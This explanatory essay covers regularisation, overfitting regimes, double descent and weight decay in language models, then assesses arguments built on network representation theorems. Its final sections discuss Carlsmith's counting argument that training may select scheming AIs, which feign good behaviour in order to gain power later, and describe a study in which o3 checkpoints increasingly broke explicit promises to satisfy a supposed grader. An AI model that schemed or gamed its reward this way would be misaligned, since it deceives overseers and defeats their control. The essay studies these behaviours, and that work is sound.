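An interpolator that predicts well may still predict worse than a network that fits the training data less closely. The interpolation theorems prove that a perfect fit exists, but not that it predicts better than a looser one. Whether it does depends on how much noise the labels contain and how fitting that noise affects predictions on new inputs.

### Why training error always favours a penalty of zero

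Suppose training minimises T(w) + λP(w), where T is the training error and P measures the size of the weights. Let w₁ be the result for a penalty λ₁ and w₂ the result for a larger penalty λ₂. Each is at least as good as the other by its own criterion:

T(w₁) + λ₁P(w₁) ≤ T(w₂) + λ₁P(w₂)

T(w₂) + λ₂P(w₂) ≤ T(w₁) + λ₂P(w₁)

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives P(w₂) ≤ P(w₁), and the first line then gives T(w₁) ≤ T(w₂). If training reaches the minimum, a larger penalty coefficient therefore never lowers the training error, so anyone who chooses the coefficient by training error will choose zero on any dataset.

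The simplest case is estimating one number t from a single observation y, which contains noise with mean zero and variance s². Minimising (y − w)² + λw² gives the estimate w = y/(1 + λ), with an expected squared error of

(λ²t² + s²)/(1 + λ)²

The first term comes from shrinking the true value and the second from the noise. The slope of this expression has the same sign as λt² − s², so the best penalty is λ = s²/t², the ratio of noise to signal.

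| Case | Best penalty | Error at λ = 0 | Error at λ = 0.25 | Error at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 2, no noise | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| t = 2, s = 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| t = 1, s = 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

In all three cases w = y fits the observation exactly, and any of them could have produced y = 2. We therefore can't tell which case we have from the existence of an exact fit or from the observation itself.

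A second measurement does help to choose the penalty. Suppose the third case applies to 1,000 quantities, and someone measures each one twice, computes the estimates from the first measurements and scores them on the second. At penalties of 0, 0.25 and 4, the average training errors are 0, 0.2 and 3.2, while the average errors on the second measurements are 8, 6.6 and 4.8. Noise in the second measurements adds 4 to the second error at every penalty, so it doesn't change which penalty is best.

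### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

In this example, any noise at all makes the best penalty positive. Models with many weights can sometimes fit noisy labels perfectly at almost no cost. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort training methods by what happens to their expected test error as the number of noisy examples grows without limit:

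- **Benign:** the error approaches the lowest that any predictor could achieve.
- **Tempered:** the error settles at a higher value, but stays finite in regression and better than chance in classification.
- **Catastrophic:** the error grows without limit in regression, or reaches chance in classification.

Nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the label of the closest training example, is tempered. Suppose noise flips 10% of the labels in a two-class problem, and the true label rarely changes over short distances. The closest example has a wrong label 10% of the time, so the method disagrees with the true rule on 10% of new cases, and more training examples do not reduce this. If the new labels are equally noisy, its measured error is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, while the true rule's is 10%. A majority vote among the three closest examples disagrees with the true rule only 2.8% of the time,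 but it no longer fits every training label.

Joining the examples with straight lines, as a one-input ReLU network can do, also gives tempered overfitting, whereas fitting a polynomial through every point gives catastrophic overfitting. At a fraction u of the way from one example to the next, the noise in the straight line has variance ((1 − u)² + u²)s², which averages ⅔s² however close together the examples are.

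A single formula can produce all three kinds of behaviour. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir study a weighted vote in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025), where an example at distance r from the new input has weight 1/r^β. The weight becomes infinite as r approaches zero, so the vote fits every training label. With d input coordinates, the distance to the i-th closest example grows roughly as i^(1/d), so its weight falls roughly as i^(−β/d).

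With two coordinates and a million examples, β = 4 gives the closest example about 61% of the total weight, so one wrong label decides the vote near it, and overfitting is tempered. At β = 2, the closest example has 7% of the weight and the closest thousand have about half, so the vote is local but no single label matters much. Luc Devroye and colleagues proved in 1998 that overfitting is benign in this case. At β = 1, the closest thousand have about 3% of the weight, so distant examples decide the vote, and overfitting is catastrophic. Overfitting is benign only when β equals d, the number of coordinates, exactly, although every value of β gives zero training error.

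Barzilai and colleagues call a method catastrophic if its error can stay above a fixed level however little noise there is. This is stricter than the definition Mallinar and colleagues use. Barzilai and colleagues note that under the earlier definition, a predictor can count as tempered even if it gives the same answer everywhere outside the training set.

Ordinary deep networks seem to be tempered. Mallinar and colleagues trained a large image classifier to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, with some of the training labels flipped. When the network fitted all the labels, flipping more of them raised the test error, and this extra error persisted as the training set grew. In a similar experiment on handwritten digits, a network trained for a single pass through the data behaved benignly. Stopping early is a form of regularisation, so choosing the regularisation includes choosing how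 long to train as well as the penalty.

### Where a linear model can hide noise

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, work out when the smallest-norm interpolator, the one that gradient descent from zero selects, is benign. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. For each k, define two "effective ranks" of the directions after the k-th:

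r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)/λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)²/(λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …)

Both count the remaining directions if these all have the same variance, and give a lower number if a few of them dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times the number of examples n. Up to constant factors, noise of variance σ² then adds

σ² · (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

to the test error. Overfitting is benign if both fractions tend to zero and r₀/n does as well, which ensures that the interpolator also learns the true rule. There must therefore be a few important directions and far more than n unimportant ones.

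For example, suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, with ten features of variance 1, each with a true weight of 1, and a million features of variance 0.0001 that have no effect on the label. Then k* = 10, k*/n = 0.01 and n/R_{k*} = 0.001, so the label noise adds about 1% of its variance to the test error. As in Nagarajan and Kolter's example, the vectors of low-variance features for different inputs are almost perpendicular, so training can use them to fit the noise in each label with little effect on predictions for other inputs.

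For a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions, overfitting is benign only under very narrow conditions. If the variance in the k-th direction is 1/(k^α · ln^β(k + 1)), overfitting is benign only when α = 1 and β is greater than 1. Mallinar and colleagues find that when the variances fall as 1/k^α with α above 1, the smallest-norm interpolator is tempered, with an excess error of α − 1 times the noise variance. Bartlett and colleagues show that benign overfitting is much more common when the number of directions grows faster than the number of examples.

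### When the best penalty is negative

The small features in this example also act as a penalty. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. This penalty adds λ to each example's dot product with itself in the equations that ridge regression solves. The million small features add about 100 to the same dot products, so an interpolator with no explicit penalty fits the ten important features almost as ridge regression with λ = 100 would.

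If the noise has variance 1, this hidden penalty is too strong. An explicit penalty of about −68 reduces the total to 32 and lowers the excess error from about 0.09 to about 0.03. Any positive penalty makes the predictions worse. A penalty close to −100 is also harmful, because the equations become unstable and the noise in the small features grows out of control.

Dmitry Kobak and colleagues described this effect in 2020. The features already supply more regularisation than the model needs, so the smallest penalty would perform best in a search over positive penalties. That result could wrongly suggest that the model needs no regularisation.

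### Interpolators with a fixed number of inputs

Many proofs of benign overfitting require more input coordinates than examples. Researchers have recently studied the case where the number of coordinates d stays fixed while the data set grows, a setting closer to most applications.

Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, measure a function's roughness by its Sobolev norm, which adds up the sizes of its derivatives up to order k. They prove, for a certain range of k, that every interpolator whose norm is within a fixed factor γ of the smallest possible keeps a constant excess error, however many noisy examples there are. A smooth function that passes through a wrong label must also be wrong in a neighbourhood around that point. As the sample grows, these neighbourhoods shrink but there are more of them, so together they still cover a fixed share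 of the inputs.

The guaranteed error falls quickly as γ grows. With five coordinates, three derivatives and the usual squared norm, it is proportional to γ⁻¹⁰, so allowing twice the smallest norm makes it about a thousand times smaller. The theorem is therefore a reason to distrust the smoothest interpolators, but a rougher one might do well.

In *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan show that gradient training can find a suitable rough interpolator. They study networks with one hidden ReLU layer and inputs spread evenly over a sphere. A small share of the units start with ordinary random weights, and the rest start active only on tiny patches of the sphere. The ordinary units fit the general trend, and the others add narrow spikes that correct the remaining error at each training point. With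 three input coordinates, 1,000 examples and patches of radius 0.0005, the spikes change the prediction at a typical new input by at most about 0.03.

Smaller patches slow training, and the training time the theorem requires grows roughly as n³. The trend the network learns is almost exactly a ridge regression, and the mix of starting weights sets its penalty. Park and colleagues therefore don't add a penalty to the loss, but they still have to choose the penalty's strength by choosing that mix.

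Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, describes the difference between good and bad interpolators in terms of information. Every interpolator must store the same amount of label noise, measured as the number of bits needed to record how the labels differ from what the inputs predict. Interpolators differ in how much of this noise reaches their predictions on new inputs. Nikolaou measures this "expressed information" by how unpredictable the answer to a new input is when the model is retrained on a fresh training set.

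In one test, 4,096 examples contained about 2,440 bits of label noise. Five methods fitted them almost perfectly, with very different results:

| Method | Expressed information (bits) | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table plus majority vote | 0.007 | 0.1% |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 6.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 12.5% |
| Single decision tree | 0.660 | 13.1% |

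The first method returns the stored label for any input in the training set. For other inputs, it takes a majority vote among training examples with the same value of the one relevant feature. Nikolaou built it to show how harmless a perfect fit to noise can be.

### A rule and its exceptions

Some labels that depart from the general rule are correct. The past tense of "go" is "went", and a language model has to remember this as well as the rule for regular verbs. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a data set in which a share ε of the labels are random and the rest follow a linear rule. The random labels stand for facts. During training they look exactly like label noise, but the model is evaluated on reproducing them as well as on applying the rule to new inputs.

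Kernel methods can do well at both tasks, which a linear classifier cannot do with any penalty. They predict from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, and they describe very wide networks with fixed random features. Here the similarity of two inputs with normalised dot product ρ is effectively aρ + bρ². Two different inputs are almost perpendicular, so ρ² is close to zero between them, but ρ is 1 when an input is compared with itself. The bρ² term therefore lets the model store individual labels. It also acts as a hidden penalty of size b, like the small features in the linear example.

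For squared loss, Farné and colleagues derive the penalty that gives the best predictions on new inputs:

λ = a · (π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − b

or zero if this is negative, since they consider only positive penalties. The expression in the outer brackets is again a ratio of noise to signal. With 10% facts, the linear part of the rule explains 52% of the variance in the labels and leaves 48% unexplained, so the ratio is 0.94. If b is 0.94 times a, the best penalty is zero, and the model applies the rule as well as any of these kernels can while recalling every fact. If b is smaller, the best penalty for the rule is positive and makes the model forget some facts. If b is larger, the model recalls all the facts but applies the rule less well.

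These kernel methods still learn the rule more slowly than the best possible method. With a fixed share of facts and squared loss, quadrupling the data eventually halves their error on the rule, whereas the best possible method would cut it to a quarter. Farné and colleagues also built a version of the task from CIFAR-10, in which cats and dogs had their true labels and cars had random ones. Kernel methods showed a similar trade-off, while deeper networks that learned their own features recalled the cars' random labels and classified new cats and dogs more accurately.

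The right penalty therefore depends on what the exceptions are. Failing to fit typing errors does no harm, but if the exceptions are irregular verbs, a penalty chosen only for accuracy on new cases may be too strong.

### Double descent

As a model gains more weights, its test error often falls at first, then rises to a peak where the model can only just fit the training set, and then falls again. This is called double descent. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) demonstrates it by fitting noisy samples of a smooth curve with more and more polynomials. The peak comes where the number of polynomials equals the number of samples, because only one combination of them then fits the data exactly, including the noise. With more polynomials, many combinations fit exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest weights.

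The same peak appears when the model stays the same and the data set grows. The table gives the expected excess error for linear regression with 100 independent features of variance 1, true weights whose squares add up to 1, and noise of variance 1. A model that always predicts zero has an expected excess error of 1.

| Examples | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.78 |
| 90 | 10.1 | 0.65 |
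| 110 | 11.1 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.41 |

Without a penalty, going from 50 to 90 examples makes the error more than six times as large. Near the peak, some combinations of features hardly vary in the sample, so fitting the noise requires huge weights on them. If a combination has strength s in the data (its singular value), fitting without a penalty multiplies the noise along it by 1/s. Ridge regression multiplies it by s/(s² + λ), which is at most 1/(2√λ). For s = 0.01 and λ = 100, the factor drops from 100 to 0.0001.

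The best penalty in every row is the ratio s²/t² from the first example, which is 100 because the noise variance s² is 1 and the average squared weight t² is 0.01. This value applies when the penalty is added to the sum of the squared errors. If the software averages the squared errors instead, the equivalent penalty is 100/n, which is 2 for 50 examples and 0.5 for 200, so a penalty copied from a smaller data set may be too strong.

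Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for linear regression of this kind, the peak in test error disappears when the penalty is tuned for each sample size and model size. A peak is therefore a reason to check the regularisation before blaming the model's size.

### What happened when researchers switched the regularisers off

Zhang and colleagues, who ran the random-label test described earlier, also trained networks on the true labels with and without their usual regularisers. One of these regularisers, augmentation, means showing the network randomly altered copies of the training images, such as different crops. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the two Inception networks.

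| Regularisers | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation and weight penalty | 89.05 | 77.84 |
| Augmentation only | 89.31 | 72.95 |
| Weight penalty only | 86.03 | 67.18 |
| None | 85.75 | 59.80 |

The top ImageNet result also used dropout, which switches off random units during training. On CIFAR-10, the weight penalty raised accuracy by 0.28 points without augmentation and lowered it by 0.26 points with augmentation. Chance can produce differences of this size with 10,000 test images, so the penalty had no clear effect. On ImageNet, the penalty added more than 7 points when it was the only regulariser. Augmentation helped on both datasets, perhaps because it adds information about which changes to an image don't change its label.

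In 2016, Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisation helps but is unlikely to be the fundamental reason why networks generalise, since the networks still did well without it. This is compatible with regularisation improving accuracy on ImageNet by 18 points. In their experiments with kernel methods, a penalty did not help on handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 it reduced the error of one model from 17% to 15%.

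### Weight decay in language models

Most language models are trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In AdamW, a common training method, the fraction removed is the learning rate times the decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the usual setting of 0.1, a weight loses 0.01% of its size per step. A setting of 3.2 removes 0.32%, so the effect of old gradient updates fades after about 300 steps instead of about 10,000. Because the shrinkage depends on the product of the learning rate and the decay setting, it makes little sense to tune one without the other.

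A language model that sees each passage of a huge text collection only once has little opportunity to overfit. Weight decay still matters because it affects how well training proceeds. Han, Bordt and colleagues (*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, 2026) trained models with up to 4 billion weights. With 20 tokens of text per weight, the weight decay values that gave the lowest validation loss (the loss on held-out text) were between 0.5 and 1.0. With 140 tokens per weight, 0.1 did better than 0.3 or 1.0.

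The best setting changed when Han and colleagues trained the models further on reasoning tasks and measured their performance on those tasks. It was then 1.0 for all the models with 20 tokens per weight and 0.3 for the one with 140. Some models that looked worse before this further training were better after it, so a validation set should measure performance on the tasks the finished model will be used for.

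High-quality text is running short relative to computing power, so developers increasingly repeat it in training. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, with as many passes over the data as helped. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. When they tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes, larger models were always better. The best weight decay was 0.8 for 150 million weights, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. This fits the theory of double descent, in which a well-tuned penalty stops larger models from doing worse.

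Kim and colleagues also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. Large groups did best when each member was trained with less weight decay and more passes over the data than is best for a model used alone. Averaging removes some of the noise each member has fitted, so the members need less regularisation.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the cost of repetition directly. In the simplest version of their formula, repeating the data adds

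P · R · N/U

to the loss, where R is the number of extra passes, N the number of weights, U the number of different tokens and P a constant that they fit to the results. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%. In a single pass R is zero, so there is nothing to reduce, and the stronger decay made the loss worse at every computing budget.

They then used a more detailed version of the formula to choose the model size and number of passes for each setting. The table gives the resulting perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

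| Different tokens | Training operations | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 250 million | 10¹⁹ | 23.13 | 20.34 |
| 500 million | 10¹⁹ | 18.52 | 18.75 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 18.16 | 16.63 |

The advantage of strong weight decay grows with the computing budget and shrinks when there is more text. The comparison is between whole recipes, which can also differ in model size and number of passes. In the third row, the formula gave two passes with 3 billion weights at the weaker setting and six passes with 1 billion at the stronger one. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the formula to models with at most 1 billion weights and 16 passes, so it may not hold for the largest models in use.

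Two other papers support the same pattern. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that more repetition requires more weight decay, up to 1.6 for a model with only 30 million weights. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that smaller batches help when data repeat, probably because their gradient noise acts as a regulariser. Dividing the documents into new sequences on each pass and regularising the token embeddings also helped. Together, these changes moved the best stopping point of a model with 153 million weights from pass 112 to pass 240.

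A poorly tuned penalty can also distort comparisons between methods. Earlier studies found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked text, beat ordinary next-word models when data are scarce. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reproduced this at a weight decay of 0.1, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the next-word model. When both used strong weight decay, their losses were similar.

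Strong weight decay does not always help. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), it had only a small and noisy effect when a finished model was trained further on a small data set. What the model had already learned from much more text may protect it from overfitting.

### Choosing the penalty with a validation set

None of these results gives a value that someone can copy to a new task. The reliable method is to try several values and compare them on examples not used in training.

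1. **Split the data three ways.** Use one part for training, a second for choosing the settings (the validation set) and a third for the final test. Keep near-copies of an example in the same part, or the validation set will reward memorisation.
2. **Try a range that includes zero.** For weight decay in a language model, 0, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 would be a reasonable start. If the best value is at the top of the range, extend it. If zero wins in ridge regression, try negative values as well.
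3. **Tune the related settings too.** Kim and colleagues kept adjusting weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes until no change to any one of them helped. The best penalty for a badly chosen learning rate may be far from the best penalty overall.
4. **Repeat the closest contenders.** Train them again from different random starts. If the difference between two penalties is smaller than the difference between two runs with the same penalty, the data do not favour either.
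5. **Test the winner once on fresh examples.** The winner's validation error is usually a little too low, as with any held-out examples used to make a choice. Zhang and colleagues make this point about early stopping. On ImageNet, their network without regularisers had a test accuracy of 63.16% at its best moment and 59.80% at the end, but choosing that moment fairly would have required a second test set.

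When examples are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. It divides the data into, say, five parts, trains the model five times, leaving out a different part each time, and averages the errors on the parts left out.

Noisy validation labels can still be used to choose between penalties. If each label in a two-class problem has the same probability p < 1/2 of being flipped, a true error of e becomes a measured error of p + (1 − 2p)e. The ranking of the penalties stays the same, but the differences in error shrink, so it takes more examples to detect them. If one class is mislabelled more often than the other, the ranking can change, so it is worth checking a sample of the labels by hand.

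Nikolaou proposes choosing between interpolators without validation labels, by training each candidate on two separate halves of the data and preferring the one whose two versions agree most on new inputs. On 15 data sets with added label noise, the excess error from choosing the wrong candidate was 60% lower than with an ordinary validation set, and about the same as with five-part cross-validation, which takes four times as much computation. However, a penalty so strong that the model always gives the same answer also produces perfect agreement, so the method is unsafe when the candidates include very strong penalties.

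Validation also cannot show whether a model remembers arbitrary facts, because a model cannot predict such facts without having seen them. If recall matters, it is better to measure it separately on facts from the training set and choose the penalty using both the validation and recall scores.

The penalty is probably too weak if validation error rises while training error is still falling, if a larger model does worse than a smaller one on the same data, or if training on two halves of the data gives very different predictions. It is probably too strong if training and validation error are high and close together, and both fall when the penalty is reduced. A large gap between the two errors is less reliable evidence of a weak penalty than people often assume. The Inception network, trained with augmentation and a weight penalty, classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly and 89.05%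 of the test images. The 11-point gap alone could not show whether it needed a stronger penalty; that would have required a run with one.

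## How to judge arguments that rest on what networks can represent

Predictions about what AI will or won't do often start from a theorem about what networks can represent. The theorem is usually correct, but the prediction also needs steps that nobody has stated. Six questions help to find them:

1. **What exists?** There may be one good network, or one good network among a great many bad ones.
2. **At what size and precision?** Some constructions need more units than any computer can hold, or weights with thousands of digits.
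3. **On what domain?** A theorem about a bounded region allows any output outside it.
4. **Found by which training method?** Gradient descent may never reach weights that exist.
5. **From how much data?** Many rules may fit a small sample equally well.
6. **Judged on which new cases?** Two networks can agree on one set of new inputs and disagree on another.

Theorems often settle whether a suitable network exists, how large it must be and on which inputs the result holds. For networks in practical use, answering questions about training, data and performance on new cases nearly always requires an experiment.

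### Universality and scale

People often argue that networks will learn any task with enough scale because they are universal. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reject a version of this argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. In that version, intelligent behaviour turns inputs into outputs, so some big enough network must be able to reproduce it.

Universal approximation supports this for continuous functions on a bounded region. It does not show that a network will learn those functions, and the only scale it concerns is the size of the network, not the amount of data or computing time. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* points out that a lookup table with one entry for each small box of inputs is universal too, but making the table larger does not supply the values of its entries.

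No network that could physically exist can represent every possible task, because an arbitrary task can take too much information to store. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, black-and-white images with 784 pixels, and an arbitrary yes-or-no rule for them needs one bit per image, which is more than the observable universe could store. The tasks that networks do learn must therefore have some structure that allows a much shorter description.

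People sometimes cite a stronger theorem. In 1994 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks, which feed their own output back in as input, can carry out any computation, and other researchers later proved the same for a type of transformer. But these theorems don't limit the resources a network needs, and according to the same post, transformers are much less powerful under realistic restrictions.

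Parity is a counterexample to the claim about learning, because a small network can represent it and widening the network does not make the gradient more informative. A weaker claim, that larger networks will learn more of the tasks people care about, is plausible. The evidence for it has to come from training networks of several sizes and checking whether error on held-out examples keeps falling. If it does, that is a reason to expect improvement at the next size up on similar data. Universality is not evidence of this, because it would hold even if the error had stopped falling.

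### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Landgrebe and Smith start from three limits of universal approximation. The theorem does not show that training on finite data will find the right weights, it applies only to fixed functions on bounded regions, and it assumes there is a stable function to approximate. They are right about all three, but they also conclude that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the general abilities of a person, is impossible.

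The argument depends on ergodicity, the property that the average along one long history of a process equals the average over many histories. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability each round. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% per round, while a typical player loses about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, the average has grown about 130-fold, but the typical player has half a per cent of the original stake. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so a machine's training data can never adequately represent the situations it will face.

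Non-ergodicity alone does not have this consequence. Anyone who watches a few hundred rounds of the gamble can estimate both multipliers and predict that most players will lose nearly everything. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems lack such regularity, so the example does not carry over to them. The argument then depends on that lack of regularity, and we can only find out by experiment whether a given task is regular enough to learn. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models already produce mostly correct syntax.

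Landgrebe and Smith's formal argument correctly shows that low error on one distribution does not guarantee low error on another, but a method can work without a guarantee. They themselves hold that the human brain responds adequately to new situations without preparation, so at least one physical system does this after a finite amount of experience. They would have to show that no trained machine can do the same.

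Their reason is that nobody can obtain an adequate model of the brain. They use this reason against the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle that a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system. Simulating a brain would require the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and a description of their surroundings. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the principle as a way to build intelligent machines. But a machine does not have to copy the brain to match its performance, just as chess programs beat grandmasters without simulating them.

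Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence from benchmarks. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which top systems scored nearly 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that several developers' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Memorised solutions inflate the score, while some of the flawed tests lower it by rejecting correct answers.

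SWE-bench Pro was designed to limit such leaks, and leading models scored only about 23% on it when it came out, though Landgrebe and Smith note that its tasks are also harder. They acknowledge that a compromised benchmark does not show that models lack the ability.

By late 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and computer proof checkers had verified some of the solutions. The solutions could not have leaked into the training data, because they did not yet exist. These results count directly against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on material missing from their training data.

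However, mathematics has fixed rules, so these results do not settle whether machines can match people in a changing workplace or a long conversation. Landgrebe and Smith suggest testing this with held-out tasks that evaluators keep renewing, and they expect machines to fail. Such failures would be evidence about the systems tested, but even a large number of them could not prove that every future machine will fail.

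### "They only memorise"

A network that can fit random labels can memorise almost anything, and some people infer from this that networks only memorise. Landgrebe and Smith come close to this view when they describe evaluation on leaked test questions as measuring "interpolation within known data", but they base that description on evidence of leaks, not on a theorem about memorisation capacity.

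The interpolation theorems support the claim that networks can memorise. Whether a particular network has only memorised can be tested on cases it has not seen. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, describe a network that Ethan Caballero and colleagues trained to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A network that had only memorised those examples would have to guess on the rest, and a random guess among the 19,999 possible sums is almost never right. The trained network generalised to problems outside its training set.

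Networks also memorise some things, as OpenAI's audit showed. Landgrebe and Smith cite another test, in which Chunyuan Deng and colleagues hid one wrong option in each of a set of multiple-choice questions. Some commercial models could fill in the missing option, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found no method that detects such leaks reliably in all circumstances.

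It makes more sense to ask whether a model memorised a particular answer than whether models memorise in general. Evaluators can test this by writing new problems after the developers have collected the training data, or by changing the numbers in old ones. If a model still gives the original answer after the numbers change, it has probably memorised that answer. If it solves many altered problems, memorised answers alone cannot explain its success.

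### The counting argument for scheming

Good results on new cases can rule out pure memorisation, but they reveal less about an AI's motives. In *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), "scheming" means performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith sets out a counting argument for expecting it:

1. To earn high reward in training, an AI that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards it for collecting gold coins, it must value gold coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself.
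2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, as long as good performance in training is a useful step towards it.
3. In this sense, there are more schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward.
4. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to select a schemer.

An existence theorem supports only the background assumption that networks can behave identically on every training case and differently elsewhere. It does not show how likely training is to produce each of these networks, or that good behaviour would help a schemer reach its goal, which Carlsmith treats as a separate and uncertain assumption.

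Carlsmith calls the inference in step 4 the strict counting argument and does not rely on it, because it may underestimate how strongly training selects. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but people still build cars. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent could halve the number of candidates. A hundred steps would cancel the advantage in numbers, and large training runs take many more.

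He puts more weight on a "hazy" version. Models seem to have many ways to become schemers and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training will avoid them. Overall, he estimates about a 25% chance of scheming in a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation and has gone through standard training on long, varied tasks. One reason to expect less scheming is that it takes extra reasoning, which could lower a model's reward.

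Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalise. In the addition example, the number of functions that fit all 992 training problems has about 430 million digits, and almost all of them fail on the other problems. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would have no chance of learning to add. They make the same objection to the hazy version, since there are also many ways to overfit while doing well in training.

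They trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we know no reason to favour one. The answer then depends on how we list the possibilities. The 2026 forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint. Likewise, counting goals can give a different answer from counting functions or weight settings. The post's author still thinks a count provides some evidence.

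Steven Byrnes, building on a point by Evan Hubinger, answers that a sensible count favours simple rules because they leave more details free to vary. Such a count, like the volume hypothesis, implies that networks will generalise. The addition example therefore refutes a count that treats all functions as equally likely, but not one over weight settings.

The revised count favours schemers only if schemers occupy more of the space of weights than honest models do, and nobody has measured this. Byrnes suggests that "pursue some arbitrary goal" may be simple to specify. Belrose and Pope doubt that trained networks have a separate slot into which any goal could go. They expect networks to have a collection of habits that people later describe as a goal. If they are right, possible goals are the wrong thing to count.

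Held-out examples expose an overfitted network, but a competent schemer would try to do well on them. The success of neural networks on ordinary new cases shows that a naive count of functions is misleading, but it doesn't distinguish a schemer from an honest model. That success is therefore weak support for Belrose and Pope's estimate that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

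### Which of several equally rewarded policies wins

Researchers can test which policy training has favoured by finding cases where the candidate policies behave differently. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay recalls a video game experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a few per cent of training episodes was enough to correct this. Countless strange rules would also have fitted the new episodes, but the agent learned the intended one.

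This remedy requires episodes in which the unwanted policy earns less reward. It may not work on a reward-seeker, a model that acts on its beliefs about what its grader (the process that scores its outputs) will reward. Such a model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish reward-seekers from models that follow their developers' intentions.

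They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies were then given a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The more a model's behaviour follows the grader's supposed preferences, the more the model is seeking reward.

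Højmark and colleagues applied this test to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards task completion | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On 14 coding evaluations, the versions also tended to side with the grader more as training went on, while their choices between other authorities changed less. In a separate open model, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

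The test does not distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that uses reward as a means to power, so these results are not evidence of scheming in Carlsmith's sense. If late o3 wanted reward for its own sake, training produced one of the specific goals that the counting argument treats as rare, which would make the count a poor guide. That would not be reassuring, because the model still broke its promises.

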